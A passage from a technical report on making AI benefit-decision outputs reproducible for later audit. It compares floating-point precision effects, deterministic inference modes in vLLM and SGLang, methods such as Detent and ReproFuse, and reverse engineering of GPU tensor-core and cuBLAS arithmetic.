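For example, suppose the density is 0.1 per nat and every shift equals the measured median, which was 0.063 nats in BF16 and 0.000018 in FP32 (between the A100 and L40S). In BF16, p is then ½ × 0.1 × 0.063 = 0.00315, or about one token in 320. In FP32, it is 0.0000009, or about one in 1.1 million.

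| Tokens generated | Chance that the output changes, BF16 | Chance that the output changes, FP32 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 61% | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.99% | 0.9% |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.99% | 59% |

The refusal letter might take 300 tokens, and the agent's whole handling of the claim 10,000. An auditor is about as likely to find a mismatch when replaying a hundred such claims in FP32, a million tokens in all, as when replaying one letter in BF16.

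The FP32 shift in this example is 3,500 times smaller than the BF16 shift, and flips are 3,500 times rarer. Each further tenfold gain in precision would make flips ten times rarer, but none would eliminate them, because some margins are always smaller than the remaining error. In the measurements, five of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark still had at least one mismatch under FP32 arithmetic. Cooper and colleagues conclude that only exact arithmetic is safe, so their remedy, ReproFuse, also fixes the order of additions.

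FP32 also helps only if the agency used it in 2035. An auditor who replays a BF16 decision in FP32 is doing a different calculation, even if it's a more accurate one. In a test reported in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, gave identical outputs under BF16 and FP32 arithmetic on only 42% of prompts, with the same BF16 weights in both cases.

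The flip formula fits the measurements fairly well, considering that it treats margins and shifts as independent. Across 18 cases, in which 0.08% to 100% of problems diverged, the median ratio of predicted to measured divergence was 1.5. Tests of batching suggest that the BF16 figures in the table may be too low for some systems. *MarginGate* (2026) reports a flip rate of 0.3% to 1.3% per token across three models and three benchmarks, counting only positions before the first difference. If the rate is constant throughout the text, the result in *Vega-Fafnir* corresponds to about 0.9% per token.

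In BF16, many of these near-ties are exact ties. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so two logits in that range are either equal or at least 0.125 nats apart. This may be why the median margin at the first difference was 0.125 nats in the BF16 runs of Cooper and colleagues. In 30 of the 59 outputs that diverged in the TinyLlama test, the two leading tokens had identical BF16 scores at the point where the outputs split. An engine needs a rule for breaking ties, such as choosing the token with the lower ID. An auditor who changes engines should check that the new one uses the same rule.

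### From a different text to a different decision

A change in the text matters to the person a decision affects only if it changes the outcome. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) proposed measuring changes in text and outcome separately, with one agreement rate for the raw outputs and another for the answers extracted from them. They ran five models ten times on each of eight tasks, using settings meant to be deterministic. None of the models had repeatable accuracy on every task.

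The rate of identical texts and the rate of matching results can be close together or very far apart. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* compares BF16 with FP16 on the same GPU, so it changes the number format but not the machine. On school-level mathematics problems, TinyLlama gave identical texts for 41% of prompts and the same final number for 58%. On programming problems, Qwen2.5-3B, a somewhat larger model, gave identical texts for only 26%, but the two programs either both passed or both failed their tests for 97.6%.

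Qwen2.5-3B was much less consistent on the mathematics problems, where 19 of 100 answers switched between right and wrong. Nine were right only in BF16 and ten only in FP16, so overall accuracy only rose from 27% to 28%. An agency that checked a replacement system only by its average accuracy would miss these changes, even though each could change a claimant's result. The Qwen test left out the model's chat template, which probably lowered its accuracy. Llama-3.2-3B, tested with its own template, got 66% right, and only 2% of its answers switched. Models may be more consistent on tasks they do well, but two cases are too few to establish that.

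Changing the inference engine can also change decisions. Pape and colleagues ran a DeepSeek reasoning model on one H100 with a batch size of one. Two engines, Ollama and Hugging Face's transformers, gave different final answers to 27% of 1,319 mathematics problems. Ollama was an outlier, since three of the other four engines came within 0.3 percentage points of transformers' accuracy on that set. In repeat tests on an L40, the largest gap between engines was 17.2 points, close to the 16.6 on the H100, so the choice of engine probably explains most of the gap. The same model's vulnerability to prompts designed to get around its safeguards also varied by 8.9 points between engines.

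Some systems decide without generating text. A classifier reads a document once and assigns it a label, which an agency might use to sort claims. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, trained 180 small classifiers and varied the batch shape, which affects how the computer processes the documents. This changed none of 226,104 labels in FP32 but 375 in BF16, mostly where the two leading labels were nearly tied. Labels changed in 31% of cases when the gap between the top two was below 0.01, but in only 0.18% when it was 0.25 or more.

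The classifier makes only one choice that can flip, while a model writing an answer makes one at every token, and each choice affects the ones that follow. Kasa and colleagues checked this by having GPT-2, an older language model, continue three prompts in BF16 with batch sizes of 1 and 32. In all three cases, the texts diverged within 14 tokens, and between 91 and 119 of the 128 tokens differed.

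A label can stay the same despite a large change in the score behind it. For one document, changing the batch shape in BF16 moved 56.7 percentage points of probability between labels without changing the top one. If an agency sent every claim with a fraud score above 80% to an investigator, a shift like this could change which claims were investigated. Kasa and colleagues found that decisions based on thresholds or rankings changed more often than labels when they altered the number format or the padding (filler that brings texts to the same length).

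They also found an exception to Cankaya's result that the content of neighboring requests doesn't matter. Some 8-bit systems choose a rounding scale from all the texts in a batch, so one person's text affects how the computer rounds another's. With batches of 256, changing only the neighbors changed 14 of 384 labels from the GPT-2 classifiers. To replay a decision from such a system exactly, the archive would need the other claimants' texts or at least the scale. Systems that fix the scale in advance don't have this problem.

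Rounding is most likely to change the outcome of borderline claims, because when the evidence clearly points to refusal, many different chains of reasoning will probably reach it. Borderline claims are also the ones people have most reason to dispute, so the flip rate could be higher among audited decisions than among all decisions. If one replay of a refused claim ends in approval, an auditor should run the claim many more times before concluding that the log is wrong.

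### Larger models, other vendors and older hardware

The two main studies, by Yuan and colleagues and Cooper and colleagues, measured divergence in models with at most 8 billion weights. Thinking Machines tested a model with 235 billion weights, but on only one prompt. The agency's system in 2035 could be far larger, and it's hard to say whether that would increase or reduce divergence. Larger models' greater confidence should mean fewer near-ties. In the study by Kasa and colleagues, changing the number format altered 3.7% of labels from the small classifiers but 0.6% from the large ones. However, larger systems also tend to use more GPUs and can write much longer outputs, both of which give rounding more chances to change the output.

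The two main studies used only NVIDIA GPUs. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026, *Beyond Reproducibility*) tested Huawei's Ascend-910 and three NVIDIA GPUs, measuring how much token probabilities varied as they changed the other requests in the batch. The variation was similar on all four devices and largest for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. Fu and colleagues didn't compare one vendor's outputs with another's. Kasa and colleagues moved FP32 classifiers from an NVIDIA GPU to an AMD processor and found no changed labels in 256 comparisons, but an auditor can infer little from this about long generated texts. Cooper and colleagues call bit-for-bit agreement across vendors an open problem.

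The GPUs in the two main studies are also only about three years apart (NVIDIA launched the A100 in 2020 and the L40S in 2023), compared with 15 years between the refusal and the audit. Both GPUs could run the same versions of PyTorch and vLLM, so the researchers could hold the software constant, but a GPU bought in 2050 may not run software from 2035.

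## Engineering trials: making inference repeatable when the decision is made

An agency can prevent many of these mismatches in 2035 by serving the model with software that always does the additions in the same order. This is much easier than working out the order afterwards, when the auditor would need the batch size at every step, the state of the caches and the autotuner's choices. Engineers have tried several methods, and each leaves the agency with fewer items to archive. Some make a decision repeatable only on the same type of GPU. Others aim for a result that a different GPU, possibly a much later one, could reproduce.

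### Keeping the order fixed under any load

The batch-invariant kernels from Thinking Machines, which made all 1,000 answers about Feynman identical, replace the three operations in a forward pass that involve long sums. One is normalization, which rescales the numbers for each token. Its kernel keeps each token's sum on one core, however many tokens there are. Another is matrix multiplication, whose kernel uses one configuration for every batch size and runs about 20% slower than cuBLAS.

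Attention is harder because its sums run over all the earlier tokens, and a long sum on a single core is slow. Engines usually split the work into enough equal parts to keep the GPU busy. For 1,000 earlier tokens, that might be four parts of 250 on a quiet server and fewer on a busy one. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of the parts. With a size of 256, the same 1,000 tokens always make three parts of 256 and one of 232.

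An 8-billion-weight Qwen model on one GPU took 42 seconds to generate 1,000 short responses with these kernels and 26 seconds without them, though Thinking Machines had put little effort into making the kernels fast. SGLang, another widely used inference engine, adopted them the same month, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34%.

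SGLang's deterministic mode also makes random sampling repeatable. For each possible token i, the engine computes a noise value Gᵢ from the request's seed and picks the token with the highest value of:

zᵢ / T + Gᵢ

If the noise follows the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, each token is chosen with exactly the probability that the earlier formula gives it. The noise comes from a hash of the seed, so other requests shouldn't be able to shift the draw, but in practice they sometimes did. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that SGLang's seeded outputs changed in all 20 tests where a neighboring request used greedy decoding or top-p, a rule that excludes unlikely tokens. The outputs stayed the same when every request in the batch sampled by temperature alone.

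### What the deterministic modes promise

*God Does Not Play Dice* defines batch invariance for a fixed hardware and software environment. If the agency turns on a batch-invariant mode, it no longer has to record batch sizes, but it must still archive the GPU type, the driver and the version of every library.

vLLM has a similar mode. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, a page of its documentation, the mode runs on NVIDIA GPUs from the A100's generation onwards, some AMD Instinct GPUs and Intel accelerators. vLLM previously required an H100 or newer. Each of these devices can repeat its own results, but that doesn't mean an AMD GPU will match an NVIDIA one. The example that vLLM gives for Huawei's Ascend processors also turns off prefix caching and the processing of long prompts in pieces, both of which save time on a busy server.

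Mathematical libraries attach similar conditions. Yang and colleagues explain that PyTorch's deterministic mode swaps in deterministic versions of operations and stops with an error if an operation has no such version. Even in this mode, repeatability is still limited to one PyTorch release and one platform. Intel's oneMKL library gives bit-for-bit identical results only if the program, the type of processor instructions and the number of threads all stay the same. Intel warns that keeping the instruction type fixed can more than halve the speed.

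Replay also depends on the number of GPUs. When SGLang's deterministic mode launched, LMSYS vouched for it only when a model ran on one or two GPUs. Later versions handle more, but the auditor still needs the same number as in the original run. Zhang and colleagues removed this dependence by using the same addition tree for any number of GPUs.

Even on the right hardware, the modes don't work equally well for every model. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested vLLM's and SGLang's modes, each with two attention kernels, on one H200 GPU. It compared complete sets of logits bit for bit, which is stricter than comparing text. On Llama-3.1-8B, three of the four combinations passed every test. On Gemma3-4B, all four had mismatches in every kind of test. When only the batch changed, each combination matched in 193 to 256 of 296 comparisons. The paper describes these results as limits of scope,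 not necessarily bugs.

The quickest way to check a logged answer is to give the model the whole text at once, as if it were a prompt, and read off the logits at each position. But the engine may use different kernels for this than for generating text one token at a time. In one of their tests, which used SGLang's Triton attention kernel on Llama-3.1-8B, the two methods gave the same logits at only 3 of 384 positions. An auditor who compared archived logits this way would find mismatches almost everywhere in a genuine log.

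Vosti is an inference engine with a machine-checked proof that batching, scheduling and caching can't change a request's logits. It passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven Llama and Gemma models. It generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode or either engine's default mode. The proof assumes that the compiler is correct and covers only one fixed configuration. An agency that uses an engine without such a proof should run these tests on its own model before it relies on a deterministic mode.

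### Cheaper ways to get the same guarantee

Batch-invariant kernels slow down every request in the batch, including those that don't need to be repeatable. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang produced 931 tokens a second in total across eleven ordinary requests, but only 415 when one of the eleven needed a deterministic answer.

Their alternative, LLM-42, lets the engine generate tokens in the usual fast way and checks them afterwards. After every few dozen tokens, the same model processes the new tokens again, all at once, in a batch of fixed shape. If the check gives the same tokens, the engine releases them to the user. If one differs, the engine keeps the matching tokens before it, replaces it with the check's token, discards the rest and continues from there. The engine also replaces the cached values from the fast run with those from the check, because small rounding differences in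 them could change a later token.

In the example with eleven requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens a second. In one test, more than half of requests never needed a correction. With the worst workload, the engine recomputed 11% of its tokens. The operator can choose which requests to check, so the agency could mark every benefit decision and leave out routine work such as translating letters. The guarantee comes from the fixed shape of the check, so the archive must include the settings that determine that shape. The method also assumes that the auditor uses the same type of GPU.

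Xin and colleagues took a different approach with Detent. They observed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that results change mainly because the engine switches kernels, or settings within a kernel, as the load changes. Detent analyzes the code that makes this choice, finds the few values through which the batch affects the choice, and fixes them before the server starts. It fixed six values for Llama-3.1-70B and nine for a Qwen mixture-of-experts model.

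On four H100s, Detent's median time per output token was 8% to 11% longer than the ordinary engines'. The engines' own deterministic modes took 2.4 to 5.7 times as long as Detent, partly because requests piled up in the queue. They still took at least twice as long in two cases where the researchers kept the load low enough to prevent queueing. In a replay test, all 512 randomly sampled answers matched bit for bit, even though the batches and caches had changed.

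The best values depend on the traffic, and in one case processing took more than four times as long with values tuned for the wrong kind of traffic as with the right ones. An operator may therefore want to retune as traffic changes. Different values can produce different text, so the archive needs to record which values were used for each decision.

The evidence on how much LLM-42 slows inference is mixed. Gond and colleagues found that checking 2% of requests raised median latency by only 3%. Xin and colleagues adapted LLM-42 to a newer version of SGLang and found that, when checking 2% of requests, it was 15% to 20% slower than Detent, even though Detent made every request repeatable. On long documents processed in bulk, LLM-42 was slightly faster than Detent as long as it checked no more than 20% of requests.

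At least one major developer, the Chinese company DeepSeek, has built batch invariance into its own models' software. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes batch-invariant kernels for both training and serving. The company replaced cuBLAS with its own matrix library and mostly stopped using split-K. It wrote two kernels for attention. One processes each sequence on a single core, and the other spreads the last few sequences over several cores so that no cores sit idle. Both add the numbers in the same order, so the engine can switch between them without changing the result. The report calls the overall overhead minimal but gives no figure.

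DeepSeek also made training deterministic. Where cores had used atomic adds, each now writes to its own buffer, and the software adds up the buffers in a fixed order. This could help an agency that retrains its system every month reproduce the weights on the same hardware. These guarantees depend on DeepSeek's kernels, so another company that served the same model with a different engine could get different bits.

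### From rare differences to identical arithmetic

None of these methods guarantees that a different GPU type will give the same result. Calculating in FP32 is the simplest way to make a match more likely, but Yuan and colleagues estimate that it doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their LayerCast method converts each layer's BF16 weights to FP32 just before using them, which takes 34% less memory than full FP32. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of problems gave different outputs across the GPU types, GPU counts and batch sizes they tested.

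LayerCast still relies on cuBLAS, which adds numbers in a different order on different GPUs. Cooper and colleagues found that decision margins under LayerCast were bitwise equal on an A100 and an L40S at only 4% of token positions. The texts usually matched because the differences were tiny. But if an auditor replays a single disputed claim this way and gets a mismatch, they can't rule out rounding as the cause.

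ReproFuse keeps LayerCast's number formats but makes every GPU do the same additions in the same order. It follows four rules.

The first rule is to use only standard arithmetic. Each step of a dot product is a fused multiply-add, which calculates a × b + c and rounds once. IEEE 754, the international standard for floating-point arithmetic, specifies every bit of the result. Tensor cores don't follow the standard, so ReproFuse avoids them. In a test of nine matrix multiplications, all gave identical bits on an A100, an L40S and an H100 under this rule, and none did with tensor cores. The rule is easy to break by accident. The researchers wrote the kernels in Triton, which used tensor cores by default even after they had turned off the corresponding setting in PyTorch.

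The second rule bans autotuning, which searches for the fastest settings on each GPU, so the kernel's settings depend only on the dimensions of the matrices. When the researchers tried autotuning, all three GPUs ended up with the same settings for only three of the nine multiplications. For the matrix sizes that the models use, fixed settings made a typical multiplication 1.4% slower and the worst-affected one 22% slower.

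Under the third rule, ReproFuse can still split a long sum into segments, but the number of segments depends only on the length of the sum, and a second kernel adds the subtotals in a fixed order. Cooper and colleagues compared this with atomic adds in 18 cases, running each version 50 times per case. The atomic version gave 50 different results in 15 of the cases. Within each case, the ordered version gave the same result every time, and it was slightly faster.

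The fourth rule is that the number of requests must not affect the order. This holds for up to 64 requests at a time while the model is generating text. At 65, the software switches to settings meant for reading prompts, and the bits change. An agency using ReproFuse would need to cap its batches at 64 or record when they were larger.

With these rules in place, the text was identical on all three GPUs for 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. In the other, one token out of 381,426 differed, in a school-level mathematics problem, but the final answer was the same on all three GPUs. The H100 gave the two leading tokens equal scores, while the other GPUs scored one higher by about four millionths of a nat. Cooper and colleagues traced the difference to attention in the model's first layer. ReproFuse replaces only the matrix multiplications that involve weights and leaves attention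 to the engine's usual kernels, which differ on the H100.

Although the texts matched, the logits often differed. Decision margins were bitwise equal at 98.4% of positions between the A100 and the L40S, but at only 9.6% in comparisons with the H100. Full agreement would require attention and the remaining operations to follow the same rules. The tests used one GPU at a time, so they didn't cover sums split across several GPUs.

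ReproFuse was faster than LayerCast in every test, by a factor of 1.17 to 1.43 on the A100 and H100 and 1.6 to 3.1 on the L40S. It is faster because it reads the weights from memory in BF16, which halves the traffic. Cooper and colleagues also plot running times for ordinary BF16 but give no overall ratio. Their tests of the first rule suggest that following it can slow computation considerably. Under it, the typical matrix multiplication took 2.4 times as long as in a 32-bit mode of the tensor cores when generating text, and 5.6 times as long when reading a prompt. A benefits agent reads long files and writes fairly short letters, so it would often face the larger slowdown.

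### Other vendors and later machines

A rule written in IEEE arithmetic should last longer than one tied to a vendor's library because another programmer can follow it without the original software. The standard dates from 1985, and its FP32 format is still in use. If a computer in 2050 has no FP32 circuits, software can emulate them with integer operations. Reproducing a result from cuBLAS requires either the original version on the original type of GPU or a reconstruction of what NVIDIA's closed code did.

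ReproFuse's code may no longer run in 2050, but a programmer could rewrite it from the rules. To check the new version, the agency could archive a few test inputs with hashes of their outputs, much as Cooper and colleagues did to compare their three GPUs. The new version could be useful even if it were very slow. If the agent took 200 seconds to generate 10,000 tokens for one claim, a replay at a thousandth of that speed would take a little over two days.

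The argument has a gap. IEEE 754 requires exact rounding for addition, multiplication, division and square roots, but not for exponentials, which attention uses to turn scores into proportions. The archive would also have to specify how the software calculates exponentials. RepDL, a deep-learning library that Yang and colleagues mention, addresses this kind of problem and aims to make training and inference identical across machines by enforcing correct rounding and a fixed order of operations.

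Another option is to make the order of addition irrelevant. Yang and colleagues describe a running total 2,098 bits wide that can hold any sum of 64-bit numbers exactly, so the computer rounds only once, at the end. The Ozaki scheme splits each number into 8-bit whole numbers, which a GPU can multiply and add without rounding. Both methods take several times as much computation as ordinary arithmetic.

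Cooper and colleagues say their argument covers any hardware that implements the standard's fused multiply-add correctly, though they haven't tested it on another vendor's hardware. The table compares the main methods, assuming the auditor has the original software and settings.

| Method | Same GPU type, different load | Another NVIDIA generation | Another vendor | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
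| vLLM and SGLang modes | Exact for some models, with mismatches on Gemma3-4B | No guarantee | No guarantee | SGLang: 24% to 36% lower throughput in tests by Gond and colleagues |
| LLM-42 | Same text for the requests it checks | No guarantee | No guarantee | Rises with the share of requests checked |
| Detent | Exact in all tests | No guarantee | No guarantee | 8% to 11% higher median latency |
| DeepSeek-V4's kernels | Exact by design | No guarantee | No guarantee | "Minimal", with no overall figure |
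| LayerCast | Text almost always the same | Text differed on at most 0.51% of problems | Untested | Up to about twice the running time of BF16, if it runs no faster than full FP32 |
| ReproFuse | Text the same in all tests | One token differed across 12 tests | Untested, but possible in principle | 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than LayerCast |

### Why providers may refuse

The provider needs extra computing capacity to make every request repeatable, while an auditor may ask to replay only a handful of decisions years later. Going by the throughput figures in these studies, a service that needs 100 GPUs at ordinary speed would need about 107 with Detent, between 132 and 156 with SGLang's deterministic mode, and 162 with Thinking Machines' first kernels. These are rough estimates, since the studies used different models and hardware. LMSYS recommended its SGLang mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility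 work, and Gond and colleagues suggest that this overhead may be why few operators use such modes in live services.

Checking only some requests takes less compute, but the provider has to know in advance which ones matter. That is easy for an agency whose system decides benefit claims. A company that sells access to a general model can't tell which requests will end in a disputed decision unless its customers mark them. Fixed kernels also make upgrades less convenient, because the provider has to archive each faster version that changes the order of additions.

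Developers have their own reason to want repeatable arithmetic. In reinforcement learning, one program generates answers and another calculates how likely the model was to give them, and rounding differences between the two can ruin the training. In one run by Xin and colleagues, the reward (the score that training tries to raise) fell from 0.733 to 0.436 with an ordinary engine. With Detent, which made the two programs agree bit for bit, it reached 0.843. A developer that builds repeatable kernels for training has already done much of the work needed to serve customers with them. However, the repeatable modes in vLLM and SGLang are off by default, so an agency that rents its model would probably have to require one in the contract.

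## Reverse engineering: reproducing old GPU arithmetic in software

If the agency made its 2035 decisions with ordinary fast kernels, the auditor has no rule for the order of additions that carries over to other hardware. A working GPU of the original type may be hard to find by 2050, in which case software on another computer would have to imitate the old GPU's arithmetic bit for bit. Several groups have done this for the basic operation of a tensor core, and another has worked out the order in which cuBLAS adds. None has yet run a whole language model this way.

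### Probing a tensor core

NVIDIA's documentation calls the order of accumulation, the rounding and the treatment of very small numbers "unspecified" (quoted in Valpey, 2025). Researchers therefore infer how the tensor core behaves by feeding it numbers for which each possible design would give a different answer. *Numerical behavior of NVIDIA tensor cores* (2021) reports such experiments on three GPUs, including the A100, and Valpey later used a theorem prover to generate the inputs.

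Hawkeye, the system built by Badash and colleagues, runs a fixed series of these tests. A tensor core multiplies small tiles of numbers, here 16 by 16. For each output, it adds 16 products to the running total from the previous step, so it adds 17 numbers in all.

Hawkeye first looks for the order in which the hardware adds the 17 numbers. It picks a group of them and sets these to large values, about a million in magnitude, that cancel out. It sets the rest to about a millionth. It then runs the sum again with zeros in place of the large values. If the hardware adds that group first, the large values cancel before any small ones are added, and both runs give the same bits. Otherwise, some of the small values are lost to rounding in the first run, and the results differ. Hawkeye repeats this for every possible group.

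The next test measures precision with the sum 1 − 1 + x, whose exact answer is x. Hawkeye keeps halving x until the hardware returns zero. On Ampere GPUs such as the A100, this first happens at 2⁻²⁵, so the tensor core keeps 24 binary digits after the point when it aligns the numbers to add them.

The same sum shows how the hardware rounds. Setting x to 2⁻²⁵ or −2⁻²⁵, half a unit in the last digit kept, gives zero, so the hardware rounds neither up nor down. Three quarters of a unit also gives zero, although rounding to the nearest value would give a whole unit. So the tensor core cuts off the extra digits, and in a further test, it did the same when writing out the result in FP32.

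Hawkeye also checks whether the tensor core normalizes each product, which means shifting it until one digit stands before the point. For example, 1.5 × 1.5 is 2.25, or 10.01 in binary, which normalizes to 1.001 × 2¹. In the sum 2.25 − 2.25 + 2⁻²⁴, normalizing the products would have pushed the last term out of range. The result still included that term, so the hardware adds the products without normalizing them. Because of this, when Khattak and Mikaitis (2025) added two tiny numbers to 2.25 on a V100 in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, the total depended on whether the 2.25 came from 1.5 × 1.5 or from 1 × 2.25.

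The last test in the series covers subnormal numbers, which are so close to zero that the format stores them with fewer significant digits. The tensor core doesn't normalize their products either. It lines up the digits as though such a product were larger than it is, so it loses small neighboring terms more easily.

### What the tests found

On Ampere, the tensor core adds the running total and the first eight products, cuts off the extra digits, and then adds the other eight products to the result. On Hopper, the H100's generation, it adds all 17 numbers at once and keeps 25 digits. Xie, Wang and colleagues (*MMA-Sim*, 2025) and Khattak and Mikaitis reached the same conclusions with their own models. Khattak and Mikaitis covered eleven NVIDIA GPUs, which fall into three groups by how they handle FP16 inputs (the later two groups treat BF16 the same way).

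| GPUs | Products added at once | Binary digits kept after the point |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 4 | 23 |
| A100, A30, A40, A2, L40S, RTX 1000 Ada | 8 | 24 |
| H100, H200, B200, RTX PRO 6000 | 16 | 25 |

The table conflicts with the earlier example from Hawkeye's paper, the dot product of [65504, 1, −65504, 1] and [1, 0.001, 1, 0.001], for which Badash and colleagues report 0 on the L40S and 0.0020 on the A100. But they also found that the two generations work in the same way, so both GPUs should give the same answer. The answer follows from the number of digits. The largest term, 65504, is a little under 2¹⁶, so its leading digit is worth 2¹⁵. With 24 digits after that one, the smallest amount the tensor core can keep is:

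2¹⁵⁻²⁴ = 2⁻⁹ ≈ 0.00195

Each 0.001 is smaller than the smallest amount kept, so it disappears and the total is 0. With 25 digits, the smallest amount is 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00098. Each 0.001 is truncated to 0.00098, the two large terms cancel, and the total is 0.00195, which rounds to 0.0020. In the models, the A100 and L40S therefore return 0 and the H100 returns 0.0020, so the paper probably names the wrong GPU.

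An auditor without the original GPU may be able to substitute another with the same tensor-core arithmetic. If the A100 and L40S share that arithmetic, their outputs differ mainly because libraries choose different kernels for them, and an L40S could reproduce an A100's matrix multiplications by running the same instructions in the same order. For 16-bit formats, a B200 could do the same for an H100, which is two years older. Nobody knows whether GPUs sold in the 2040s will match any from 2035.

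To replay arithmetic in FP8, an 8-bit format, the archive has to identify the instruction as well as the GPU. Khattak and Mikaitis found that one instruction on the H100 adds FP8 products with only 13 binary digits after the point, while another converts the numbers to FP16 first and adds them in a different pattern. Badash and colleagues say that the auditor only needs to know which GPU did the work, but that is too optimistic for FP8.

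### How far to trust the models

Hawkeye's models matched the hardware bit for bit in all 100,000 random tile multiplications that Badash and colleagues tried. Xie and colleagues tested each instruction with more than a million sets of inputs, and Khattak and Mikaitis used 10 million in most of their settings. The only remaining mismatches in these tests were in the bits attached to "not a number" results. As far as Xie and colleagues know, the software that runs models doesn't use those bits.

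If a software model matches the GPU in all of 10 million random tests, its true mismatch rate could still be as high as 3 in 10 million, at 95% confidence. An AI model with 100 billion active weights performs about 60 trillion of these 16-product steps over 10,000 tokens, so at that rate almost 20 million of them would be wrong. The real rate is probably far lower, because the recovered designs are simple and cutting off digits leaves few special cases for a software model to miss. But random tests can miss a fault if they never produce the kind of input that triggers it. In one of Khattak and Mikaitis's settings, an incomplete model of the A100 passed all 100,000 tests.

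AMD's GPUs need separate models. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani, 2026) covers three generations, and its models matched each on 10 million random inputs. The designs have little in common. For 16-bit inputs, the MI100 adds a small group of products exactly and rounds once. The next generation adds products in pairs with ordinary rounding and turns subnormal numbers into zero. The MI300 cuts off digits much as NVIDIA's GPUs do, but rounds downward when it adds the running total, so reversing every sign in a sum can change the size of the result. The researchers had no access to AMD's fourth generation.

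They also found an error in a published description. Xie and colleagues had written that the MI300 keeps 31 bits at one stage, but hardware tests showed 32. The code Xie and colleagues released was already correct. Besides the L40S example, Hawkeye's paper has a similar error. It gives the result of one rounding test as 2.25 × 2²⁴ − 5, which FP32 cannot represent because its numbers of that size are all multiples of four. An engineer in 2050 who rebuilt a tensor core from either paper's text could easily get it wrong. The archive should therefore include working code, test inputs and the hardware's outputs for those inputs.

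### From one instruction to a whole multiplication

A model of the tensor core gives the result of one instruction. A matrix multiplication in a language model chains hundreds of these instructions for each output, and the library determines how they are chained. Khattak and Mikaitis do not try to imitate how NVIDIA's libraries do this.

Yang and colleagues reverse engineered cuBLAS's arithmetic. They first recorded which kernels the library launched, which narrowed down the method. They then placed a large number L, its negative, and a tiny number r in a row of zeros, and so found where the library splits a sum.

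Suppose a kernel adds eight terms as two groups of four, numbered 0 to 3 and 4 to 7. The researchers put r at position 0 and move the pair L and −L along the row. With the pair at 1 and 2, r is lost when added to L, before −L cancels L, so the output is zero. The same happens at 2 and 3, and at 3 and 4, where L is still in the first group. At 4 and 5, the pair cancels within the second group and the output is r, so the second group must start at position 4. In the earlier example of 576 products, one pass revealed all three parts. The output stayed at zero until the pair reached position 192, and returned to zero only at 383, where the pair straddled the next boundary.

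Testing every matrix size this way would be impossible, but cuBLAS chooses from a limited number of methods, and its interface reports some information about the choice. For one family of operations, the researchers made 8.25 million queries to find every result the library could return. They produced a table for each type of GPU and each major version of cuBLAS that gives the order of additions for any matrix size.

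They then wrote their own kernels from these tables. On NVIDIA's GB300, the kernels matched cuBLAS exactly for 110,753 of 110,813 random FP16 sizes, each tested with ten sets of inputs. The other 60 triggered the bug that makes cuBLAS drop the end of some sums. On the H100 and GB200, the kernels matched in 99.8% of comparisons, and the same bug caused the remaining mismatches.

Yang and colleagues call their record of the order a descriptor. It contains only the choices that can change the bits.

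| What the descriptor records | How it changes the result |
|---|---|
| The instruction, and how many products it combines before rounding | Sets the number of roundings |
| Whether the result joins the running total in the same rounding or a second one | One or two roundings per step |
| Whether a short leftover step comes first or last | Changes which products share a rounding |
| Where the kernel cuts the sum, and whether each part takes neighboring or alternating terms | Changes the subtotals |
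| The number formats of the subtotals and of the total that combines them | Changes how much rounding each one undergoes |

The descriptor leaves out settings that affect only speed, such as the tile sizes in a plain matrix multiplication.

A descriptor of this kind belongs in the archive. Without it, an auditor who wanted to know how cuBLAS added up a particular sum would need the old library and, in practice, the old GPU to run it on. One table covers every decision made with the same GPU type and library version, so the agency needs to store it only once. The matrix size depends on how many requests shared the GPU, so the auditor would use the batch size logged for each step to find the matching entry.

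The table alone is not enough to reproduce the arithmetic in software, because the rebuilt kernels still run on NVIDIA's tensor cores. Yang and colleagues assume that each instruction adds its products exactly and rounds once. This is harmless on the original GPU, where the hardware does the adding, but it contradicts the tests that found that tensor cores cut off digits. To do without the GPU, an engineer would have to take the order of instructions from the descriptor and the arithmetic inside each one from a model such as Hawkeye's. Yang and colleagues expect descriptors to carry over to other machines but haven't tested this. Descriptors probably wouldn't be enough between an A100 and an H100, because the two tensor cores keep different numbers of digits.

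Many engines also use kernels from outside cuBLAS. If the source is open, the operator can save both the source and the compiled code. Yang and colleagues wrote a program that checks whether two compiled kernels must always give the same bits. It made no false matches in tests on 51,152 configurations, though it often failed to recognize equivalent kernels. Since it needs only the code, an auditor could compare a recompiled kernel with the archived one without the old GPU. However, the check covers only PTX, and compiling PTX to machine code can still change the order of operations.

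### What a replay on a CPU would cost

Imitating a tensor core in software is slow. On an Apple M4 Pro, a processor used in laptops, Badash and colleagues needed about 50 seconds to multiply two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers. That is 4,096³, or 6.9 × 10¹⁰, multiplications with an addition each:

6.9 × 10¹⁰ / 50 s ≈ 1.4 × 10⁹ per second

A language model does roughly one multiplication and addition per active weight for each token. (In a mixture-of-experts model, the active weights are those that the token actually passes through.) For 10,000 tokens and 100 billion active weights, the time is:

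10,000 × 10¹¹ / (1.4 × 10⁹ per second) ≈ 7 × 10⁵ s

This comes to eight to nine days on one such processor. The estimate leaves out attention, which would probably add less than a tenth for a text of this length, and several smaller operations. It assumes that the processor runs at the same speed with matrices of other shapes and has quick access to all the weights. These take up at least 200 gigabytes, which is more memory than a laptop has. The 10,000 tokens include those that the agent reads, so a claim with 40,000 tokens of medical records would take over a month. The other requests in the original batch don't add to the time, because the auditor needs only their number and lengths.

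This is practical for a single disputed claim. All the tokens in a logged text are already known, so many processors can check different parts of it at once. A hundred processors would need about two hours if the work divided evenly. Badash and colleagues made little effort to speed up the code and suggest that a GPU version could be faster.

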